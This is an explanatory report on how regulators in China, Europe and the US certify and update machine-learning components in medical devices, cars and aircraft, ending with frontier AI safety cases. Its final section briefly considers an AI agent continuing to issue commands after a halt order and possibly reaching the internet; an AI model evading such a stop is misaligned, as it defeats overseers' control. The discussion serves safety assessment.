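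They propose requirements that state the safety result an aircraft must achieve, whatever its type. Regulators would set these according to the risk of the operation, with separate branches for structures, control systems and AI. An applicant could show compliance by traditional methods, a system safety analysis, or a combination of the two, but all three routes would have to provide the same level of safety.

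China already reorganised its rules for small aeroplanes along similar lines in 2022, following Europe and the United States. Ding and colleagues would extend the approach to other low-altitude aircraft, and eventually to all civil aviation.

For the runway finder, a rule might allow seriously wrong guidance no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. The developer would probably choose the combined route, using DO-178C for the conventional software and a system safety analysis for the network and its monitor. That analysis needs a failure rate for the network, which Ma's bound could supply. But the example with a PAC-Bayes monitor reaches only 0.32%, so the developer would need much stronger evidence or a way to limit the harm from wrong guidance.

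The proposal depends heavily on what counts as equal safety. An assessor can compare two failure rates, but comparing a failure rate with a record of careful software development is much harder. Regulators accept such a record for conventional software because they don't trust anyone to calculate its failure rate. Ding and colleagues don't explain how an assessor would decide that a failure rate and a development record are equivalent.

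Their AI branch is also the least developed. It draws mainly on the EASA and FAA roadmaps and includes useful techniques, such as formal verification and real-time monitoring, but has no specific tests or limits for a network. They suggest doing much of the testing on a "digital range", a large simulation of aircraft, airspace and operations that regulators would keep updating with flight data. The range could reveal dangerous interactions between aircraft that tests of a single design would miss. If it were used to test camera networks, its generated images would need the same checks against real images as those from a driving simulator.

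### What the research leaves out

Engineers who want to use these ideas still lack targets. Xiao and Zhu, who work for companies in the state-owned aircraft group AVIC, write in *Analysis of the application prospect of artificial intelligence in avionics system* (2024) that there is no clear way to design aircraft systems according to EASA's roadmap and no industry standard for the stability and robustness of AI avionics. Dong's checklist and Ding's AI branch don't provide such a standard, because neither sets a minimum amount of data or a maximum acceptable error.

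Like the 3/n rule, a PAC-Bayes bound holds only for the kind of data used to compute it. This is a particular weakness for Ma's interference classifier, because someone who deliberately jams satellite signals can choose a type of interference that the network has never seen. The bound doesn't cover that case, however many ordinary signals the developer collected. The developer would need separate tests of deliberate attempts to fool the network, and a backup that didn't depend on recognising the interference.

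The research offers much less on pilots. Dong and colleagues tell developers to consider how authority is divided between the pilot and the AI system, but they don't propose a way to measure whether pilots notice the system's mistakes. For the runway finder, whether pilots notice mistakes could matter more than reducing the error bound from 6.4% to 2.5%.

COMAC's involvement keeps the research relevant to real aircraft, but it also means a possible applicant is helping to develop the methods that would be used to judge its products. CAAC would need reviewers who hadn't worked on those methods. Researchers could help the reviewers by publishing a complete example with its data, code and failures. Christensen and colleagues released the code for their collision-avoidance system, so others can repeat the checks.

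## Changing a learned component after approval

Developers often retrain their models to use new data and fix mistakes that customers report. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the new version can do better on average and still fail cases that the old one got right. Approval of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if both have the same design and nearly the same training data. Because nobody can trace what each weight does, the developer can't rerun only the tests that a change affects, as an engineer can with conventional software.

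### A better average and a worse scanner

Suppose the developer of the nodule program adds new training images and retrains the network. The developer then tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 nodules, 100 of which were imaged on one older type of scanner. All the numbers are invented.

| Source of the scans | Nodules | Old version finds | New version finds | Newly found | Newly missed |
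|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanner type | 100 | 88 | 80 | 2 | 10 |
| All other scanners | 900 | 812 | 840 | 38 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 40 | 20 |

Overall sensitivity rises from 90% to 92%, but on the older scanner type it falls from 88% to 80%. At a county hospital that has only the older type, the program would miss 20 of every 100 nodules instead of 12. The hospital might not notice, because no one there knows about a nodule that both the program and the doctor missed.

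Separate results for each scanner type would show the loss if the test set has enough nodules from each. If only ten nodules came from the older type, the new version would find about eight instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The developer can learn more from the same scans by comparing the two versions nodule by nodule. On the older scanner type, the new version lost ten nodules that the old version had found and gained two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If the developer treated 88 and 80 as results from different scans, the figure would be about 12%, and the developer might dismiss the drop as noise. The comparison also produces a list of the 20 newly missed nodules. An engineer reading it would probably notice that half of them come from the older scanner type, which supplied only a tenth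 of the test set.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A developer that tests ten scanner types at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing has changed. When a scanner type triggers an alarm, the developer should collect more nodules from that type.

Repeating the clinical trial would be expensive and would not reveal the problem. A trial with 116 nodules, like the worked example in CMDE's 2023 guideline, would include about 12 from the older scanner type, and the new version would miss only one more of those than the old version.

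### Which updates CMDE reviews

CMDE's 2019 review points and its 2022 guideline distinguish two kinds of update. An algorithm-driven update changes the algorithm, for example its structure, programming framework or type of input data. CMDE normally treats this as a major update. The 2019 text also classes an update as algorithm-driven if the developer discards the old training data and retrains the model on an entirely new set.

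A data-driven update only adds training data. It is major if the algorithm's performance, evaluated on the same test set and measures, is statistically different from its performance at the last registration.

Before releasing a major update, the developer must apply to change the product's registration. If the model is built into a scanner, this is the scanner's registration. The developer handles minor updates through its own quality management system.

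The update to the nodule program is data-driven. In the paired comparison, 40 gains against 20 losses would be very unlikely if the versions were equally good, so the update is major and the developer has to apply. If the developer used a test that ignored the pairing, the rise from 90% to 92% would not be statistically significant. The developer could then call the same update minor, and a reviewer might never see the new version.

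If the developer applies, the reviewer can ask for results by scanner type, since CMDE requires an analysis of such factors in a first application. An update that leaves overall sensitivity unchanged is more worrying. If the other scanners had gained 8 nodules instead of 28, overall sensitivity would have stayed at 90%. A developer that compared only the overall figures could then treat the update as minor and release it, even though sensitivity had fallen on the older scanner type. CMDE could prevent this by requiring the comparison for every scanner type the product claims to support.

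Using the last registration as the baseline is a good rule because it stops a developer from losing half a point with each release and calling every loss insignificant. Using the same test set each time is riskier. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions that are no better than the old one, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one does would be 40%. Results on the same scans are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a developer should still confirm its chosen version on unused scans.

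Some programs could keep learning from the scans at each hospital. CMDE requires the developer to switch this function off or to keep what the program learns out of clinical use. The developer can release an improvement learned this way only through the ordinary update process. The restriction is reasonable, because if 500 hospitals each had their own version, no single test result would apply to all of them.

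### Agreeing on changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The plan, which the developer submits with its application, describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

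For the nodule program, the plan might allow retraining on new scans from scanner types the product already supports. It might require that overall sensitivity not fall and that sensitivity on each scanner type fall by no more than three percentage points. The new version's sensitivity falls by eight points on the older type, so the developer could not release it under the plan. If the plan set a requirement only for overall sensitivity, the same version would pass.

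The stricter plan needs much more data. Suppose the two versions are equally good on one scanner type but disagree on 12% of the nodules. To have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than three points, the developer needs about 1,050 nodules from that type. For ten types, the developer needs more than 10,000.

Agreeing on changes in advance saves time, which can matter to patients. If hospitals use the program on scans containing 10,000 nodules a month, a real improvement of two percentage points in its detection rate finds 200 more nodules each month. During a six-month review, the old version would miss 1,200 nodules that the new one would have found. The weakness of a plan is that the developer judges its own results, using criteria written before anyone knew what would go wrong.

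CMDE's 2022 guideline has no equivalent route, and the revision on its current drafting plan would be the natural place to add one. The FDA's guidance also allows updates that a device makes automatically, or that differ between sites, if the change control plan covers them. This is considerably more permissive than CMDE's position on models that keep learning.

### Updating cars over the air

Carmakers send updates to cars already on the road, often wirelessly ("over the air"). By the end of 2024, SAMR had received reports of 4,047 such updates. They covered 486 million vehicles, or about 120,000 per update, counting a vehicle once for each update it received.

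In February 2025, MIIT and SAMR issued a joint notice that sorts updates into four groups. A law firm's summary, CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, sets out the requirements:

| Update | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the main technical parameters unchanged | File the update, then release it |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Obtain a product change permit and file before release |
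| Affects automated driving at Level 3 or above | Obtain a permit under the vehicle approval rules |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

The notice added parameters on perception and positioning, driver assistance, parking and interaction with the driver. Retraining a Level 2 network would probably leave these parameters unchanged if it used the same cameras and offered the same functions. The carmaker could file the update and release it, even if the new network missed more pedestrians at night. At Level 3, the same change would need a permit, so an assessor could ask about night driving. A company that uses one model at several levels might therefore release a new version first in Level 2 cars, where the driver is expected to catch its mistakes.

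The technical guide annexed to the notice requires the carmaker to assess an update's effects before release, verify the new functions and code, and keep a record of the original and later versions. The carmaker must also tell the user what will change and get the user's agreement. The guide does not require the carmaker to run the old and new versions on the same cases.

SAMR also supervises extra testing of Level 2 systems after approval, generally for up to 24 months. According to MIIT's explanation of the notice, the tests are meant to find previously unidentified hazards and problems caused by changes in traffic rules or surroundings. They could show that a network's performance at night had declined, but the guide does not explicitly require the manufacturer to repeat them for each new version.

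GB 44496-2024, the mandatory standard on software updates, covers the manufacturer's update management system and the technical requirements for the vehicle. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that a January 2026 amendment applied it to vehicle types whose makers seek approval on or after 1 July 2026. A standard of this kind can help ensure that a car installs the right software safely, but it is less useful for judging whether a retrained network drives better than the old one.

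Shanghai is stricter with automated cars on trial. Under measures in force since 30 October 2026, a joint working group of city agencies must approve software updates before an operator installs them during demonstration operation, the trial stage closest to commercial service. At earlier stages, a simpler procedure applies if the update adds no driving function, does not change the operating conditions and does not materially alter the software's architecture. A retrained network could meet all three conditions and qualify for the simpler procedure at those stages, but it would still need the working group's approval during demonstration operation.

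### Finding out from the road

Tests before release will miss some losses in performance, so regulators also need data from cars in use. GB 44497-2024 requires a data recorder in automated cars. Xinjiang's trial rules refer to this standard and require the recorder to capture at least 90 seconds before a crash or system failure. They also require the operator to keep the data for at least a year.

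Such a record can help explain a crash, but it can't show by itself that an update caused it. To check, an investigator would want to run the old version on the same camera images and see whether it detected the obstacle. This is possible only if the manufacturer kept both the images and the old software.

For Level 2 cars, the February 2025 notice requires manufacturers to report crashes that happen while the system is in use. They have 48 hours, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed or the crash has a major social impact. They must also file quarterly and annual reports on less serious events, such as the system switching itself off after a failure. According to CMS, these reports include the total distance driven with the system active, so regulators can calculate how often such events happen per kilometre.

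A quarterly total can still hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million km a quarter with the system active and normally has two automatic shutdowns per million km, or 100 in all. Halfway through the next quarter, an update raises the rate to three per million km. The total for that quarter is 125, and a rise from 100 to 125 could be chance. If the manufacturer instead counted by software version over both quarters, it would have 150 shutdowns in 75 million km with the old version and 75 in 25 million km with the new one, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. Counting by version also puts cars whose drivers decline the update in the right group, because they still run the old software.

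A mandatory standard now being drafted could make such comparisons easier. It covers the exchange of safety-event data between vehicles, manufacturers' platforms and a national supervision platform, for both driver assistance and automated driving. The project formally began on 30 September 2026 and has an 18-month schedule, so the standard is unlikely to appear before spring 2028. Requiring each report to include the software version would make the standard much more useful.

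### Recalls and the 2026 campaign

Manufacturers already use updates to carry out recalls. SAMR counted 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, covering 4.07 million vehicles, more than a third of all vehicles recalled in China that year.

Xiaomi used software updates as the remedy in two recalls of its SU7 in 2025. In January, it recalled 30,931 cars because a software timing problem could stop the parking assistant from detecting stationary obstacles. In September, it recalled 116,887 cars because the motorway driving assistant could fail to recognise, warn of or deal with some extreme situations. The September problem more closely resembles a weakness in a learned component, but SAMR did not attribute either problem to an earlier update.

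A limited search found no Chinese recall that a regulator blamed on a retrained model. Such cases may be rare or hard to detect. Xiong Lu, who heads the automotive school at Tongji University, warned in August 2025 that a company could introduce a defect with one update and cover it up with the next. A draft notice that SAMR (2025) prepared with MIIT that month would bar companies from hiding defects through updates or sending customers versions they had not fully tested.

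In China's largest auto recall so far, eleven carmakers announced recalls and software updates over emergency door releases on 21 August 2026, according to CNA's *China launches biggest ever auto recall campaign over door handle safety* (2026). Huang (2026), in *China launches record auto recall over electronic door safety*, puts the total at about 4.27 million vehicles. The recall offers little evidence about learned components, but it shows that regulators can get much of the industry to act on the same day.

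The four agencies' year-long vehicle-quality campaign began six days later. It covers both testing and whether manufacturers have kept complete logs. The Next Web's *A rethink for China’s carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026) reports that carmakers may not change technical parameters over the air once test samples have been sealed. This is meant to stop a company from having one configuration tested and selling another.

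The 2025 notice lets a manufacturer change a parameter with a permit, so The Next Web overstates the ban when it sums up the Chinese position as "do not change it". It contrasts that position with European rules, under which a manufacturer assesses whether an update changes what the regulator approved. If retraining leaves the listed parameters unchanged, a carmaker could have one network tested and then send customers another without breaking the Chinese ban.

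Under the campaign, regulators can name a company publicly, suspend its models from the catalogue of approved vehicles or stop it from filing new ones. CMS lists fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for companies that fail to file required information and then ignore an order to correct this. For a large carmaker, such a fine would be negligible compared with the sales it would lose if a model were suspended.

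### Why aircraft developers freeze the model

Under CCAR-21, CAAC must approve a major change to a certified design, while the certificate holder can handle a minor one by a method that CAAC accepts. CAAC does not seem to have published a rule on whether retraining is a major or minor change. Retraining the runway finder's network would probably be a major change, because new errors could mislead a pilot close to the ground.

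Suppose the developer adds images of 40 snowy runways and retrains the network. The camera, the code and the size of the network stay the same, but the developer still has to repeat the tests on unfamiliar runways, the robustness tests and the comparison between the trained network and the version on the aircraft's computer. Because this is expensive, the developer will probably wait to release several improvements together, leaving pilots to fly in the meantime with a weakness it already knows how to reduce.

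Letting the network learn in flight would avoid the wait, but 200 aircraft each landing four times a day could produce 800 untested versions daily. According to a glossary by The Air Current, a frozen model on suitable hardware can give the same output every time for the same input. Its test results therefore remain valid for that version. This is why EASA's first approvals and the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 are limited to models that do not change in service.

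CAAC could agree on a retraining procedure in advance, much as the FDA does for medical devices, but the developer would need new test data each time. Once its engineers have studied the network's mistakes on the 60 held-out runways and retrained it to correct them, those runways no longer count as unfamiliar, so the developer has to find and film another 60 to support the same claim about the next version.

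## Reusing safety evidence between China, Europe and the United States

How much safety evidence a developer can reuse with a second regulator depends on what the two regulators have in common. They may share only concepts, such as keeping test data separate from training data. They may share technical requirements, so that one document or test can satisfy both. Or one may recognise the other's approval without asking for the evidence. China shares concepts with Europe and the US in aviation, vehicles and medical devices, but it shares detailed requirements for learned systems mainly in automated driving. A foreign approval of a complete product does not automatically count as a Chinese approval in any of the three sectors.

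### One set of requirements for automated cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the same technical requirements for automated driving in two legal forms, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185). The requirements do not cover driver assistance.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents, lists what GTR 26 requires. The manufacturer must run a safety management system and write a safety case showing that the car can perform the whole driving task. It must test the automated driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After the cars go on sale, it must monitor them and report safety problems. The cars must also record safety-relevant data.

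Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach makes it easier for countries to agree, because they don't have to set pass marks such as how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect. It also means two assessors can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough.

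WP.29 may adopt a guidance document in March 2027 that should reduce such disagreements, though it will not be binding. According to draft explanations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer can judge test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and traffic rules, but none of these is enough by itself. Test participants should resemble the system's future users, so they cannot all be engineers.

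The UN texts compare the system with a "competent and careful" human driver, much as GB 44721-2026 does. Under a July proposal for the guidance, also catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they applied this comparison and how they allowed for national differences. A manufacturer that built its model of such a driver from German motorway data might therefore have to justify or rebuild it for Chongqing.

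### Why the approval itself doesn't travel

The two legal forms exist because countries belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, when one country's authority approves a vehicle type, other countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise the approval. The 1998 agreement sets shared technical requirements but does not provide for mutual recognition. China, the US and Canada belong to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

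The 1998 agreement suits the US because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so there is no government approval for another country to recognise. It also leaves governments a lot of freedom. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each member is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of a GTR. If it concludes that it can't, it notifies WP.29 in writing and gives the reason. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety management and safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

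R185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. Blocking the regulation would require objections from more than a fifth of the 62 members, which means at least 13. That looks unlikely, because more than half the members took part in the June vote and supported the regulation unanimously.

A Chinese carmaker can still seek an R185 approval from a European authority, because the 1958 agreement doesn't require the manufacturer to come from a member country. Other countries that apply R185 would accept that approval, but MIIT would not have to accept it for the same model sold in China. A German carmaker entering China would also need MIIT's approval. Both companies could reuse much of their evidence, but a second assessor would have to review it.

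Recognition can be incomplete even within the 1958 system. In September, associations of carmakers and suppliers opposed a proposal to require the authority that approves a vehicle to also certify the company's management systems. They warned that two or three authorities could then be approving the same system. Mutual recognition of safety management systems is now a listed topic for the next phase of UN work.

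### Did China lead?

Chinese and European accounts differ on China's role in developing the GTR. SESEC says that China led the work. *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) says the same in its headline, but its text describes joint leadership by China, the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan.

UN session records suggest that the drafting group was jointly led. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces a statement in which China's representative thanked the group's six co-chairs, who came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the UK and the US. The records also show that Japan and Canada presented several of the group's progress reports.

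China was still an important contributor. It is vice-chair of the working party above the drafting group, and it co-chaired an earlier group on what automated vehicles should be able to do. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) cites MIIT as saying that China led the drafting of the core contents and submitted dozens of proposals. The session records don't show who wrote which provisions, so they can't confirm or refute that China led the drafting.

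### What the Chinese standard adds

China's representative told the UN working party in January that the Chinese rule started from the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions. SESEC lists finer distinctions between Levels 3 and 4, clearer safety boundaries, stronger duties to inform users, and test scenarios designed for Chinese traffic.

China's standardised test scenarios are likely to add the most cost for a foreign manufacturer, because its European track tests may not have included them. The UN approach lets an assessor choose confirmation tests to suit the system, its operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. MIIT describes the standardised scenarios as an addition to that approach. They make results easier to compare between cars.

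Different traffic can also change how much evidence a claim needs. Suppose the figures in the earlier example come from a European safety case. In that example, 600 clean runs supported a claim of fewer than one serious event per 10 million km because cars met a stopped vehicle only once every 50,000 km.

Suppose that cars meet a stopped vehicle every 10,000 km on the Chinese roads where the system will operate. They would have 1,000 encounters in 10 million km instead of 200, so the system would have to fail in fewer than one in 1,000. The manufacturer would need 3,000 clean runs. It could reuse the original 600 if the vehicles and conditions were similar, and add 2,400. If the European runs contained no electric cargo tricycles, they would do little to show that the car stops for one.

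### The second phase, and end-to-end systems

In November 2026, China joined Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US in asking WP.29 to authorise amendments to both UN texts. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the proposal is for at least two rounds, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. It is unclear whether WP.29 granted the request at its November session. The second-phase group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

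End-to-end systems are on the agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. Japan has proposed identifying the problems, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the texts. Its October paper lists limited insight into the network's decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty in finding the cause of a crash.

Japan then collected views from governments and companies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that R185 already works for end-to-end systems and that such systems shouldn't be a special case. They also considered explainability and root-cause analysis important. Japan now wants to discuss the regulatory response, which could be an amendment or only new guidance.

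The two views may be hard to reconcile in practice. In May, SAE International proposed guidance that would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving its system during testing. If the system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. With a modular system, an engineer might find that the detector missed a cyclist. With an end-to-end system, if the crash happened in low sun, the engineer could replay the scene without it and see whether the car braked. That would identify a trigger, but it would not show what the network had learned wrongly, or whether retraining had removed the fault or only fixed that scene.

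More specific rules can be harder for new technology to meet, as in driver assistance. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, say that end-to-end technology can't fully meet the current regulatory frameworks, and point to an EU exemption for new technologies. An exemption can get a car onto the market, but a regulator elsewhere has little reason to accept the evidence prepared for that exemption.

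In another paper for the second phase, the UK and its vehicle approval agency examined whether an authority could approve an automated driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid repeating the same assessment for every carmaker that bought its system. But the system's safety depends on the car's brakes and where the sensors are placed, and the supplier might withhold information the carmaker needs. The paper suggests still validating the system in the vehicle, so some testing would have to be repeated.

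### Medical devices: shared principles, local patients

China joined the International Medical Device Regulators Forum in 2013 and chaired it in 2018. Its members, which include the US and the EU, write common guidance, but the forum doesn't approve devices and can't require a member to accept another's decision.

In January 2025 the forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They call for independent training and test sets, clinical data that represent the intended patients, and assessment of the doctor and software together where that matters. They also cover clear information for users and monitoring after release. CMDE's guidelines contain most of these ideas, usually in more detail. This overlap helps a developer plan one set of records for several countries, but the principles don't specify how many nodules a test set should contain.

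Gao reports that China's medical device standards are more than 90% consistent with international ones. The figure covers all medical devices, so it is weak evidence that the standards for machine learning are consistent.

An American company that wants to register its nodule program in China can reuse its description of the network, its risk analysis and its labelling records, as long as they include the breakdowns CMDE asks for. A 2018 Chinese guideline also allows foreign clinical trial data if the trial was ethical, lawful and scientifically sound. The applicant must consider whether differences in patients, medical practice or review requirements affect the results.

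The nodule-detection program might perform differently in China, because Chinese patients may have more tuberculosis scars and county hospitals may use scanners that were missing from the American trial. A small Chinese study could check for a large drop in performance but could not replace a full test. If the program found 90 of 100 nodules in Chinese patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. The company could rule out a drop in sensitivity to 70%, but it could not show from these patients alone that sensitivity was above 85%.

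The software's benefit also depends on the doctors using it. If American radiologists find 85% of nodules unaided and 90% with the software, it improves their detection rate by five percentage points. Less experienced doctors might gain more because they miss more nodules unaided, or less because they reject some of the software's correct marks. The company may therefore have to repeat the reader trial with Chinese doctors, even if the software works well on Chinese images.

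The American and Chinese versions can also diverge. Under an FDA change plan, the company might release four retrained versions in the US in a year while the Chinese product still contained the first one. Test results and complaints from American hospitals would then concern a different network from the one in Chinese hospitals. The company would have to test both networks or hold back the American updates.

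### Aircraft: agreements to rely on each other's work

Aviation has the oldest arrangements for avoiding repeated assessments. The US and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005 and added detailed airworthiness procedures in 2017. The EU and China's agreement took effect in September 2020. Under such agreements, the authority where a product was designed certifies it first, and the other authority validates that certificate. The validating authority can rely on the first authority's findings and concentrate on differences between their rules, new technology or matters it considers especially important for safety.

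COMAC's C919 airliner shows how much work validation can still involve. CAAC certified it in September 2022. In April 2025, EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, told the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle that European approval would take another three to six years. That would put EASA's approval between 2028 and 2031, about five and a half to eight and a half years after CAAC's.

EASA has little experience of relying on CAAC's findings for a large airliner, and it has to understand the C919's design well enough to oversee it in European service. The delay doesn't mean that EASA has found the aircraft unsafe. The C919 is mostly conventional, and it uses an engine that EASA and the FAA had certified years earlier. If such an aircraft takes this long, EASA is unlikely to accept an unfamiliar machine learning component on the basis of a Chinese certificate alone.

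If a company took the runway finder from Europe to China, the bilateral agreement would let CAAC rely on EASA's review of the camera housing and ordinary software, because both authorities know what that evidence should look like. CAAC would first have to decide whether it agreed with EASA's method before relying on its review of the network. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard could eventually help, but it is still a draft, and CAAC would still need to accept it once it is published.

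China raised a similar problem with new types of aircraft in its 2025 paper to ICAO, which said that countries lack a clear way to distinguish categories of unmanned aircraft and that this hinders imports and exports. Regulators including CAAC, the FAA and Singapore's authority discuss certifying such aircraft in a regional working group. Neither the paper's proposals nor its account of that group mentions machine learning.

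### Evidence that can't leave the country

Chinese data rules can prevent a developer from sending a foreign regulator evidence that the regulator would accept. China's 2021 rules on automotive data treat video from outside a car as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. The same requirements apply to data about sensitive places such as military sites. The two mandatory standards on vehicle location data will add requirements in October 2027.

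A carmaker that finds its network missing pedestrians on Chinese roads therefore can't simply send the footage to engineers in Stuttgart. It can blur the faces and plates first, but this may remove details the network relied on. Or it can test the network in China and export only the results. A European assessor would learn, for example, that the car missed 12 people out of 400, but would have to travel to China to check whether the labels were right.

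For health data, Chinese rules from March 2024 generally require a security assessment before a company exports sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year. Below that number, the company usually needs a standard contract or a certification. Scans from 2,000 identifiable patients would therefore normally need only a contract or certification, and properly anonymised scans do not count as personal information. China's separate controls on human genetic resources do not cover medical images.

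The US limits transfers in the other direction. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts giving Chinese companies access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even with names removed. It exempts de-identified data that a regulator requires to approve a medical device. The American nodule company could therefore submit trial scans to the NMPA more easily than give them to a Chinese partner for retraining.

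For vehicles, the larger obstacle is a January 2025 US Commerce Department rule that bans cars with automated driving or connectivity software from companies under Chinese ownership, control or direction, starting with model year 2027. Restrictions on connectivity hardware start with model year 2030. The rule covers passenger vehicles and exempts some software finished before 17 March 2026 if no such company changes it afterwards.

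This exemption fits badly with learned components. A carmaker could keep using an old Chinese perception network only if the Chinese supplier never retrained it, even to fix a dangerous weakness. A newer network would be barred however good its safety case, because the rule is about who could control the software or obtain the car's data. European carmakers that buy Chinese driving software face the same ban in the US, so they may need two systems and two sets of evidence. Governments often revise such restrictions, so developers should check the current rules before relying on a threshold or exemption.

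### What a developer can take to China

The table assumes that a developer has approval in Europe, or has met the American requirements, and is now applying in China. It also assumes that the developer can legally transfer the evidence to China.

| Evidence | Medical devices | Road vehicles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of data collection and labelling | Reusable if they contain CMDE's breakdowns | Reusable in the safety file | Reusable if CAAC accepts the method |
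| Tests of the model on stored data | Partly reusable; Chinese patients and scanners need their own results | Partly reusable; local road users and conditions need their own results | Partly reusable; depends on the runways and light in the Chinese application |
| Hazard analysis and safety argument | Partly reusable; clinical risks may differ | Partly reusable; hazard rates and the driver benchmark need Chinese data | Partly reusable; CAAC may set different conditions |
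| Tests of the whole product | Partly reusable; CMDE may want a trial with Chinese doctors | Confirmation tests to be redone under Chinese standards | Partly reusable under the bilateral agreements |
| Review of the company's processes | Partly reusable; the NMPA can inspect for itself | Partly reusable; MIIT's review to be redone | Partly reusable; CAAC can rely on the other authority's oversight |
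| Plan for updating the model | To be redone; an FDA change plan has no force in China | To be redone under the Chinese rules on updates | To be redone with CAAC |
| Experience from products in use | Partly reusable if the version is the same | Partly reusable if the version and traffic are similar | Partly reusable if the version and operations are similar |
| The approval itself | To be redone | To be redone | Partly reusable; CAAC validates the foreign certificate |

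## What sector certification offers for the assurance of advanced AI

A nodule detector has a single use, which the regulator knows before the review begins. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models and agents, which have no single fixed use. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software and discuss a rash. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so it can run programs or send messages by itself. People in the field call the most capable of these systems frontier AI. None of the approval routes described so far was written for general-purpose models or agents.

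### The case for borrowing

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, made an early argument for borrowing from certification. It argues that AI companies and governments could use safety cases, as aviation and nuclear power already do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose safety documentation for frontier AI. The paper's concern is that outsiders can't check AI companies' safety claims or work out who is liable when something goes wrong.

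The diplomatic argument is that China, the US and other governments that distrust each other helped write UN driving regulations based on safety management, safety cases, testing and incident reports. Frontier AI developers have begun to adopt similar practices, which governments could align.

Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve that have done so.

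OpenAI has gone further in its published documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be hard. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduces safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

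An assessor could test that last claim with repeated drills, much as a laboratory tests a car's brakes, but would have to judge separately whether 35 seconds is fast enough. An agent that issues five commands a second could issue 175 before it stopped. That would matter little in a sealed test environment but a great deal if the agent had reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This resembles third-party vehicle testing, except that OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope with them. A carmaker can't sell a car that fails its tests.

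Chinese researchers are doing similar work. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University co-wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes safety cases in its research agenda. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. It takes developers from identifying risks to governing them, and most of its steps are similar to those used to prepare a vehicle safety file. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings.

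### What a general-purpose model lacks

Certification depends on a bounded operational design domain, a list of known hazards and a product that stays the same after testing. A general-purpose model has none of these when its developer releases it.

A carmaker can limit an expressway driving system so that it won't switch on in a village, but a chatbot accepts any text, and an agent can also combine actions. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps can follow about ten trillion different sequences. Nobody can test them all or know how often each will occur in use, so the developer can't convert a test score into a rate of harm, as a carmaker can with tests involving stopped vehicles.

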